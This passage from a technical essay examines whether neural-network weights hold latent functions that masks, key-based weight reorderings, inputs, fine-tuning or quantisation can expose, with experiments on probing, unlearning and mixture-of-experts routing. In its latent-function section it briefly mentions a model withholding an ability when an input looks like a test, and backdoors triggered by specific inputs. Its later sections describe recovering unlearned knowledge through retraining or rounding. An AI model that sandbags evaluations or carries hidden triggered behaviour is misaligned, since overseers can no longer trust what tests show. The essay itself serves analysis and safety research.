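and here K(θ) is only the seed plus a short program. If F takes millions of bits to describe, the mask has to supply nearly all of them. Weights from a truly random source have no short description, but the outcome is much the same. Their values have nothing to do with F, and the chance that they happen to save a given number of bits falls by about half with each extra bit.

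In the opposite case, the key is short. Suppose a fixed, public procedure turns the weights and a 256-bit key into a good image classifier. K(F|θ) is then at most 256 bits plus the length of the procedure. If every description of the classifier without the weights is much longer, the weights contain almost all of the information needed to specify it.

A mask computed by a rule can also have a short description, even if the mask is large. Wanda's mask for the largest LLaMA model has about 65 billion entries, but the instructions for producing it are a one-line formula and 128 passages of text. At 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per passage and 15 bits per token, the text is only about 4 million bits, and it contains no answers to the test questions, so the pruned model's skill at those questions must come from the weights.

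When the instructions include labelled examples, their length is informative only in comparison with a control that runs the same mask search on random, untrained weights. Suppose a search uses 300 labelled images, in ten classes, to find a mask under which the network classifies new images well. If everyone already has the images, the labels take 3.3 bits each, or about 1,000 bits in all, which is a short description of a mask that may have millions of entries. But if the same search with the same images works equally well on random weights, then K(F) is also only about 1,000 bits plus the search program, and the trained weights have not shortened the description.

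### Hidden networks and innocent ones

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) gives a real example of the short key. Its method reorders the weights within each layer instead of deleting any, but the same logic applies because every weight keeps its value. A key of a few hundred bits determines the order. Guo and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on four image tasks at once, each using its own ordering of the same weights. The tasks included CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

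| Task | Trained alone | All four in one network | Trained alone, group normalisation | All four, group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 93.35% | 90.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% | 68.22% | 65.81% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.73% | 97.87% | 96.75% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.52% | 97.83% | 97.11% |

The main result, in the first pair of columns, is that accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with four tasks in one set of weights. However, this version also stored separate normalisation parameters for each task, so the key alone was not quite enough to recover a task. The last two columns use group normalisation, which needs no such stored statistics, and the largest loss there was 3.3 points.

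A key of a few hundred bits turned the network into a CIFAR-10 classifier, while the wrong key left it no better at a hidden task than a random network. The obvious way to get such a classifier without these weights is to train one, and the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10's training set alone come to about 166,000 bits. By this measure the weights do contain the hidden tasks, since the key supplies far less information than the training labels would.

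Guo and colleagues then tried something similar with innocent networks, which they had trained on only one dataset, with nothing hidden. They trained a second network on a different task and paired each of its weights with one in the innocent network so that the total difference in value was as small as possible. Then they moved the innocent network's weights to the positions of their counterparts in the second network. The table gives accuracy after this reordering.

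| Innocent network trained on | Reordered for CIFAR-10 | Reordered for SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 95.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 93.02% |
| SVHN | 91.46% | – |
| GTSRB | 89.51% | 93.45% |
| *Direct training on the task* | 93.35% | 97.87% |

A network trained only on traffic signs became a fairly good classifier of animals and vehicles after its weights were reordered, with no change to their values. Both premises of the inference hold, yet the information about CIFAR-10 came from the new ordering and not from the traffic-sign network. A single ResNet-50 layer with 36,864 weights has about 10 to the power 152,336 possible orderings, so specifying one takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits per weight. Many models store each weight in 16 bits. Free reordering is therefore almost as powerful as writing new weights, and the original network provides little more than numbers of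 suitable sizes.

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the two situations. A network deliberately trained on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scored 92.84 per cent on CIFAR-10, about two points more than the network trained only on CIFAR-100 scored after reordering. Guo and colleagues concluded that an inspector who flags every network that some rearrangement makes accurate would raise many false alarms. They also proved that finding such a rearrangement is computationally hard in general. The descriptions differ far more than the accuracies do, with a few hundred bits needed for the hidden task and about half a million for one layer of the network trained only on CIFAR-100.

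### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers were arguing about a version of this problem by the late 1980s. Their question was what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One simple answer is that the object's states must map onto the program's states in such a way that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, every ordinary object runs every program of a basic kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set out the argument for a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B:

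1. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and call the rock's states in these intervals s₁ to s₇.
3. Let a mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and let b mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

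The same procedure works for any machine with a finite number of states and no input. Searle argued similarly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of Wordstar, a word processor. He concluded that computation is not a physical property, and that an object computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing.

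Chalmers replied that a mapping must cover more than what actually happened. Nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that b would still have followed a if the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03. A genuine implementation must also have a physical counterpart for every rule of the machine, including rules that this run did not use. Putnam's mapping reproduces only a trace, the record of a single run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of a machine executing a program.

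Chalmers also found that his requirement was easier to meet than it first appeared. A rock meets it for every machine without inputs if the rock has a clock, which is a part that reliably steps through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which is a part that stays at whatever setting it has. For machines with inputs, a memory of all past inputs can replace the clock, as long as the object gives the right outputs. For example, a device that simply outputs zero, with a dial and a memory attached, would count as running a program that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero regardless.

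To exclude such cases, Chalmers required the machine's state to consist of separate parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the object, with the regions affecting one another as the program specifies. Fake implementations are still possible in principle, but they become enormous. One with three parts triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thought even these should not count, but he left open how to exclude them. One option he suggested was to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each of the program's rules.

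A masked network easily meets these requirements. It responds correctly to inputs that nobody has tried, and its separate parts interact in a definite way. Masking also creates a new object, because removing connections changes what causes what, whereas Putnam reinterprets the rock without changing it. Chalmers's account therefore implies that the subnetwork really runs F, but not that the whole network does, unless some part of the whole network already goes through the right steps. The account also does not settle how much of the subnetwork's design was already in the weights.

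Other replies to Putnam address that more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), Jack Copeland objected that Putnam can construct the mapping only after the computation is known, whereas people use computers to get answers they do not yet have. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagined using a waterfall to choose chess moves. A program would have to translate chess positions into waterfall states and the waterfall's behaviour back into moves, and this program would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not and that needs similar time and memory.

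Aaronson's conjecture resembles the statement that K(F|θ) is about equal to K(F), with chess as F and the waterfall as θ. His condition on time and memory is a useful addition, because K measures only program length. A program of a few hundred bits might specify a mask and still need billions of years to compute it.

### Probes, patches and maps

Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty whenever they fit a tool to a network and attribute the result to the network. A probe, for example, is a small model trained to extract a given piece of information from another network's activations. If it succeeds, either the activations already express the information clearly, or the probe has learned the task itself.

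Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

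| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the 1,000-neuron probe could have done nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

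Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but criticized the control task's random labels as too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured description length instead of accuracy and reported that this removed the need to tune the probe's settings for selectivity.

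*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind to test probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed their controls.

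Activation patching carries a similar risk. Researchers copy some of a network's activations from one input into its run on another, and if the output changes as expected, they infer that the copied activations carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how this inference can fail, using a network with three hidden neurons. Neurons h₁ and h₃ both equal the input x, h₂ is always zero, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Neuron h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies.

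| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₁ and h₂ copied from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, with only the sum h₁ + h₂ copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Copying both neurons has no effect. Copying only their sum raises it from 1 to 5 but leaves their difference at 1, so their values become 3 and 2. The output then changes as if the researcher had patched h₃. The behaviour is real, but the network never produces it this way, because h₂ doesn't take its new value on any input.

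Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Patching a single direction in one layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8 per cent. They recommend repeating such a patch without its causally disconnected part (h₁ in the example). If the effect is genuine, it should remain. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply by Wu and colleagues that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. It also warns that a learned patch can activate such a pathway even when its change is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs. An effect from a small change therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses the pathway.

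The closest parallel to masks in random networks comes from causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by mapping its activations onto the algorithm's variables. Researchers swap a variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats causal abstraction as an account of what it is to implement a computation, so the choice of permitted mappings matters as much as it did for Putnam's rock.

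Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer and that the algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers.

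The experiments also included networks that cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible enough mapping, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The version with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a mapping with eight layers agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model.

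Sutter and colleagues also tested the mapping on names they had not used to fit it. Agreement with the algorithm fell sharply, which suggests that the mapping had learned facts about particular names rather than a general correspondence. Their theorem proves that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs.

### Tests for containment

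These cases suggest four tests for the claim that trained weights contain a function which only some mask brings out.

One test is whether the mask can be described in far fewer than K(F) bits. A mask specified by a short key or a simple pruning rule passes, but one with millions of freely chosen entries does not. The comparison should count everything used to choose the mask, including training labels, stored statistics and the number of searches tried. Trying a million rules and reporting the best adds at most 20 bits, while tuning a million scores separately can add millions.

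The result should also beat the random-weights control. For a fair comparison, the control network needs the same architecture, examples and search, as well as weights of similar sizes. In Ramanujan and colleagues' masked ResNet-50, the spread of the random values alone made a difference of seven points. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their spread but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network beats such a control, its weights supply something useful for F, although this may be as general as edge detectors, which would help with any image task. Containment is therefore a matter of degree, so the size of the advantage matters.

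The subnetwork must also succeed on inputs that the search did not use. Otherwise the mask may have stored the answers, as the memorising probes did. The new inputs should differ in the respects that matter, like the new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. Success on them is still not sufficient, because a mask search can generalise like any other training. Supermasks on random networks, for example, also classify unseen images well.

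The last test is whether a change that occurs in practice produces the behaviour. Companies prune models, store their weights at lower precision and fine-tune them, and a behaviour that appears after one of these steps matters even if nobody searched for it. A function behind a 256-bit key will not appear by accident, since a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, but anyone with the key can activate it. This test is more about how much a latent function matters than about whether the weights contain it.

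| Case | Short description | Beats random weights | Works on new inputs | Occurs in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermask on a random network | No | No | Yes | No |
| Innocent network, reordered to match a trained one | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Network with tasks hidden under keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with the key |
| Language model pruned by Wanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is marked "probably not" because Guo and colleagues did not reorder random numbers to match a trained model, though random numbers with a similar spread should work about as well. The "yes" for Wanda is also an inference. The method uses no answers to the test questions, so a randomly initialised language model would still perform at chance after pruning.

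### How much weights can hold

Since K(F) − K(F|θ) cannot exceed K(θ), any set of weights is limited in what it can contain. A weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, and training appears to use far less. Morris and colleagues measured this by training small GPT-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which gave each sequence 704 bits with no pattern to learn. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits.

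Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These are lower bounds, because SGD may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other measurements are lower still:

| Source | What the weights stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | about 2 |
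| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in small add-on weights | at least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a figure for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model, in this case Qwen2.5-1.5B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used small transformers. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, probably because the data, models and training lengths differed, but all are far below the number of bits a computer uses to store a weight.

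Capacity limits how many unrelated functions a network can hold. If knowing one function does not help to describe another, the bits that the weights save in describing each one cannot add up to more than the network's capacity. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 10 million weights can hold about 36 million bits. That is enough for about four unrelated functions that each need 8.8 million bits, the number needed to specify a mask that keeps 30 per cent of the weights. At 0.78 bits per weight, the network can hold only 7.8 million bits, which is too few for one such function. The number of possible masks, 2 to the power 8.8 million, does not raise this limit. Wortsman and colleagues' random network with 2,500 tasks is consistent with the limit because the information about the tasks was in the masks rather than the weights.

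Each function added to a set of weights leaves less of this space for the others, as Guo and colleagues' hidden networks show. When they hid ten networks in one ResNet-50, each with its own key and all for the same task, the networks' average accuracy was 1.5 points below that of a single network on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points below on CIFAR-100. The losses were larger in the smaller ResNet-18. Each hidden network was about as accurate as a separate network compressed to a tenth of the size. Related functions can need less space because they can share parts, such as the edge and texture detectors that many image tasks need. Guo and colleagues' rearrangements prevent this sharing because they scramble the parts.

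Large language models have much more capacity in absolute terms. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, so it cannot have memorised most of its training data, and it probably uses all its capacity. Even so, an unrelated function of 8.8 million bits would take up only about 0.03 per cent of it. The limit means that such a model cannot hold everything its masks could produce, but it leaves ample room for a few specific hidden functions.

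## How a subnetwork can do what the whole network never does

A mask removes weights from a network and adds none. If removing a few weights produces a new behaviour, those weights must have been blocking it, or combining with the others to produce something else. Spare capacity does not explain how a network can contain a behaviour it never shows. Very small networks show how this happens, and why it matters which inputs are included when we say "never".

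### What "never" covers

Let S be a given set of inputs. A network never shows a behaviour on S if no input in S produces it. If some subnetwork does show that behaviour on S, the behaviour is a latent function of the network on S.

The smallest useful choice of S is a set of test inputs, because anyone can run them all to check that the network never shows the behaviour on S. A wider choice is all the inputs that users are likely to send. Nobody can list these, but a random sample gives a statistical limit. If the behaviour is absent from n random inputs, then with 95 per cent confidence it appears on fewer than about 3/n of realistic inputs. Finding no instances in 10,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a behaviour that appears in 300 of every million queries. The widest choice is all possible inputs. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 to the power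 4,699 of them, which is too many to test, so a claim about all inputs has to rest on an argument from the weights.

The choice of S separates latent functions from three things that resemble them. A model may have an ability that nobody has prompted for, such as translating a language that its testers never tried. It may perform a task in some circumstances but withhold the ability in others, such as when the input looks like a test. Or it may have a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

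| | Test inputs | Realistic inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability nobody has prompted for | Not shown | Shown on some | Shown on some |
| Withheld ability | Not shown | Usually shown on some | Shown on some |
| Backdoor | Not shown | Rarely or never shown | Shown with the trigger |
| Latent function on all inputs | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The right input brings out the behaviour in the first three rows, but the behaviour in the last row appears only if the network itself is changed. A model that withheld an ability on every possible input would also belong in the last row.

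### Three small networks

The networks below take two inputs, a and b, each greater than 0 and at most 1. ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the rule the neurons in earlier examples followed. The activations and outputs shown are for a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

| | Cancelled | Silent | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(b) | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − 10) | ½[ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] |
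| Hidden activations | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0 |
| Output | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weights removed | The last output weight | The −10 | The output weights of the first two units |
| Output afterwards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| New function | a + b | a + b | Half the distance between a and b |

All three networks give the same output on this input, and none of them shows its new function on any input in the set.

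In the cancelled network, two units compute b, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The result is a, whatever b is, even for inputs outside the stated range, so testing the output reveals nothing about b. A probe could still read b from either unit's activation, since both rise and fall with b. The cancellation is also visible in the weights, because the two units have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing ones. Two copies in a real network would rarely match so well. If the last weight were −0.98, the output would be a + 0.02b, and careful measurement would detect the 0.02b. But two groups of units can also cancel each other while computing b in different ways, and then no matching pair of weights would stand out.

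The silent network has a unit that receives b − 10. This is never more than −9, so the unit outputs zero on every input in the set. Neither the network's output nor the unit's activation depends on b. Deleting the unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tests units by removing them would conclude that this one is useless. The sum inside the unit before ReLU does vary with b, and a tool that records such sums could detect this. The only other evidence is in the weights, which show that adding an input of at most 1 to −10 can never give a positive sum. In a deep network, the same arithmetic gives much looser limits because each unit's largest value depends on many other units. The −10 is an offset, equivalent to a weight on a constant input of 1. It is the largest weight in the network by magnitude, so a pruning rule that deletes the smallest weights would keep it.

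The assembled network outputs the larger of a and b, which it computes as half their sum plus half the distance between them. The last two units supply the distance, and the network uses them on every input where a and b differ. Removing the output weights of the first two units leaves half the distance, and removing those of the last two leaves the average of a and b. A probe can read the distance from the activations, but this isn't evidence of a hidden function, because the network needs the distance to find the maximum. The weights contain no suspicious offset and no pair that cancels. The four output weights allow 16 masks, which produce 15 different functions, and nothing in the network indicates which of them someone will care about.

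An assembled function therefore comes more from the mask than the other two do. A large network has an enormous number of possible combinations, so we need the tests for containment to tell whether a particular one was in the weights in any useful sense.

### Inputs that act as masks

An input can switch off part of a network, as a mask does. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, its outgoing connections have no effect on the network's output for that input. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025), a study of how consistently networks respond to small changes, describes a simple way to find the part that remains active. It runs one input, then drops every unit that ReLU sets to zero, along with that unit's connections.

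For a network with one hidden layer, the output can be written as

f(x) = v · D(x)(Wx + c)

where W and c are the hidden layer's weights and offsets, v is the list of output weights, and D(x) is a grid of numbers with a one on the diagonal for each active unit and zeros elsewhere. Once D(x) is fixed, no further ReLU is involved and the network is a plain weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *REALM* (2026) states the same result for networks of any depth. Each on-off pattern corresponds to one region of the input space, and within that region the network is a single linear function. A ReLU network is in this sense a large collection of simple subnetworks, with the input selecting which one runs.

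The choice of active units carries a lot of information. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, trained a network on MNIST and recorded which units in its last hidden layer were on for each image, ignoring how strongly they responded. They then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar patterns. This method made 158 errors on 10,000 images, compared with 161 for the network's own output. In an untrained network, the patterns in that layer had no visible structure.

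Some latent functions can therefore appear without any change to the weights, if an input switches off the right units. In the assembled network, for example, the first two units are off when a and b are both negative, and the whole network outputs half the distance between a and b. With a = −0.2 and b = −0.8, the output is 0.3. The function is latent on positive inputs but not on all inputs.

No input can do this for the cancelled network, because its two copies of b switch on and off together, and the mask has to remove one and keep the other. The silent unit switches on when b is large enough, but it then adds b − 10 to the output instead of b. In general, an input can switch off a unit and everything that depends on it, but it cannot remove an individual weight from a unit that stays on.

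Even among whole units, many patterns are out of reach. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number for one hidden layer of m units with n inputs and random weights:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. With 10 units and 2 inputs, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns. The remaining 968 correspond to subnetworks that a mask can select and an input cannot. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives all 2^m patterns, but the inputs that produce them need not resemble anything realistic.

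Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, depth does not on average add many more patterns, although in principle it could. They also counted the patterns on planes through the input space of networks trained on MNIST. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns out of 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) conceivable ones.

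Large language models have units that resemble the silent one. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model with 66 billion parameters in which more than 70 per cent of the neurons in some layers never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Either nothing can activate these neurons, or they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. Most neurons that are inactive on one input do activate on others. In the fact-recall task studied in *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons that were off for one example stayed off for all of them. Even if a mask allows a neuron that never activates to do so, the neuron may not contribute anything useful.

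### Models that run only some of their parts

Mixture-of-experts language models make this selection explicit. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in a single layer. The input determines which combination runs, so most combinations never run.

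In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better combinations of experts go unused. They used the model's own correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the router's choice in the final layer with 32 alternatives of the same size, by the probability each gave to the next token of the solution. The rows below group tokens by the average probability across the alternatives.

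| Average probability | Share of tokens | Router's choice | Best of the 33 | How often the router's choice was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

On the hardest tokens, the best combination raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points, and the router's choice was best less often than a random pick would be. Three other models showed similar patterns. Training helps explain this. It scores only the experts that run, so the router gets no signal about how the others would have done.

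This comparison overstates how good the alternatives are, however. Picking the best of 33 after seeing the correct token gives up to five bits of information about the answer at every step, so some gap would appear even if the alternatives differed only by chance. Two other results suggest that part of the gap is real. Yoon and colleagues changed two models' success rates on competition mathematics by retraining only the final router, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters. In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) raised accuracy by 7 to 15 per cent by adjusting the mix of experts for each question, using similar questions the model had already answered correctly but not the answer to the new one.

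These models could already do mathematics, so the unused combinations improved an existing ability. The best evidence that removing part of a network can restore an ability that seemed lost comes from fine-tuning.

### An ability under a wrapper

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, usually with small steps. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning removes old abilities or only hides them. They used simple tasks so that they would know exactly what each model could do before fine-tuning.

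The main experiment used a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings of the letters a, b and c. The model learned several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurred. In the version most relevant here, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples were about counting a's and one was about counting b's. The model counted a's with 100 per cent accuracy and b's with 27 per cent.

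Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings edited so that the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. After 10,000 small steps, it was 99.9 per cent accurate on strings with this regularity and 0 per cent accurate on strings without it, so it had not learned to count b's at all. Meanwhile, its accuracy at counting a's on strings without the regularity had fallen from 100 to 2.3 per cent so, judging by its output, it had almost completely lost its original ability.

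Jain and colleagues looked for the ability inside the model by scoring each neuron. They multiplied the neuron's weights by the gradient of the error on counting a's, which estimates how much deleting the neuron would reduce that error. Deleting the 5 to 15 highest-scoring neurons restored the model's ability to count a's, and its performance on the new task fell correspondingly. They call the deleted part a wrapper, a small addition that changes the result of an existing computation.

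They found the same thing in a transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program directly into weights. The program counted a's, so they knew what the original weights did. After fine-tuning on strings with a similar regularity, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points.

The wrapped ability is closest to a cancelled function. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, so the model was counting them and a later step changed the answer. But the wrapper used the count in a new task instead of offsetting it to zero, so the match is not exact.

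Jain and colleagues found the wrapper using pruning scores computed from examples of counting a's with the correct answers, so their method could not have revealed an ability that nobody suspected. The model has, by a rough count, 10,000 neurons of the kind they pruned, and a mask that names 15 of them takes only about 160 bits. But a program that counts letters is also very short, so the mask's shortness is weak evidence that the ability was in the model rather than in the mask. The stronger evidence is that the model certainly had the ability before fine-tuning.

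In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can hide an ability on some inputs while leaving it usable on others. They trained a model with three different tokens that each meant "count", then fine-tuned it to count b's using only one of them. The model could no longer count a's when given that token, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided it had seen enough examples of counting b's in its original training.

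Fine-tuning does not always preserve the old ability. With large enough steps, it destroyed the compiled counting program, and further training with small steps could not restore it.

The largest models in this study had 91 million parameters, wrote children's stories and were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. The researchers tested them with probes and retraining instead of pruning, so the result does not show that a mask would have worked. In one version, fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 56 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 steps it was 75 per cent, compared with 81 for the control, so the earlier training had made twists quicker to recover but no more common in the end. Another fine-tuned version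 finished at 94 per cent, and the fine-tuned models also became better at predicting the text of stories with twists than the control ever did.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning provides a similar test in larger language models. It is further training meant to remove specified knowledge, such as private facts or copyrighted text, while preserving everything else. If this training only suppresses the knowledge, the model should still contain it.

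Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined this in two models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, after unlearning facts about celebrities. They measured each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer as its activation multiplied by the rate at which the answer's probability rises with that activation. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 that lowers the probability by 0.1 per unit has an influence of −0.2. Erasing a fact should reduce the positive influences. For most of the methods they tested, the larger change was an increase in negative influence, which suggests that unlearning mainly made neurons suppress the answer. Among results from models of this size, this is the closest to the cancelled network.

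Retraining supported this interpretation for some methods. The researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others, where its accuracy had been zero. Llama's accuracy rose to 68 per cent for one unlearning method and 53 per cent for another, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It reached 18 per cent for a third method and 15 per cent for one that Yang and colleagues designed to prevent the build-up of negative influence. After retraining on 1,000 unrelated instructions, Llama scored between 13 and 33 per cent, no better than guessing. Qwen reached 64 per cent for one unlearning method and at most 36 per cent for the others.

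*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which modest extra training restored forgotten knowledge, and *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) says standard training tends to disable unwanted abilities instead of removing them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more generally that existing unlearning methods suppress the output while the internal activations keep the knowledge. Some of this knowledge may not be latent on all inputs, since emphasising keywords was enough to revive it in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025).

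### Recovery by rounding

Retraining is an imperfect test of unlearning because it can teach a model something new. Rounding the weights, known as quantisation, avoids this problem because it uses no examples of the forgotten text. Companies routinely do this to make models smaller and cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it can bring back much of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

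One experiment took a model trained on the Harry Potter novels and combined two methods of making it forget the text with two methods of protecting its other knowledge. The forgetting methods were gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimisation, which treats the text as an example of a bad answer. To protect other knowledge, training either included related text or penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on that text. The table shows how closely the model's continuations of passages from the books matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

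| Model | Before rounding | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimisation, related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference optimisation, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

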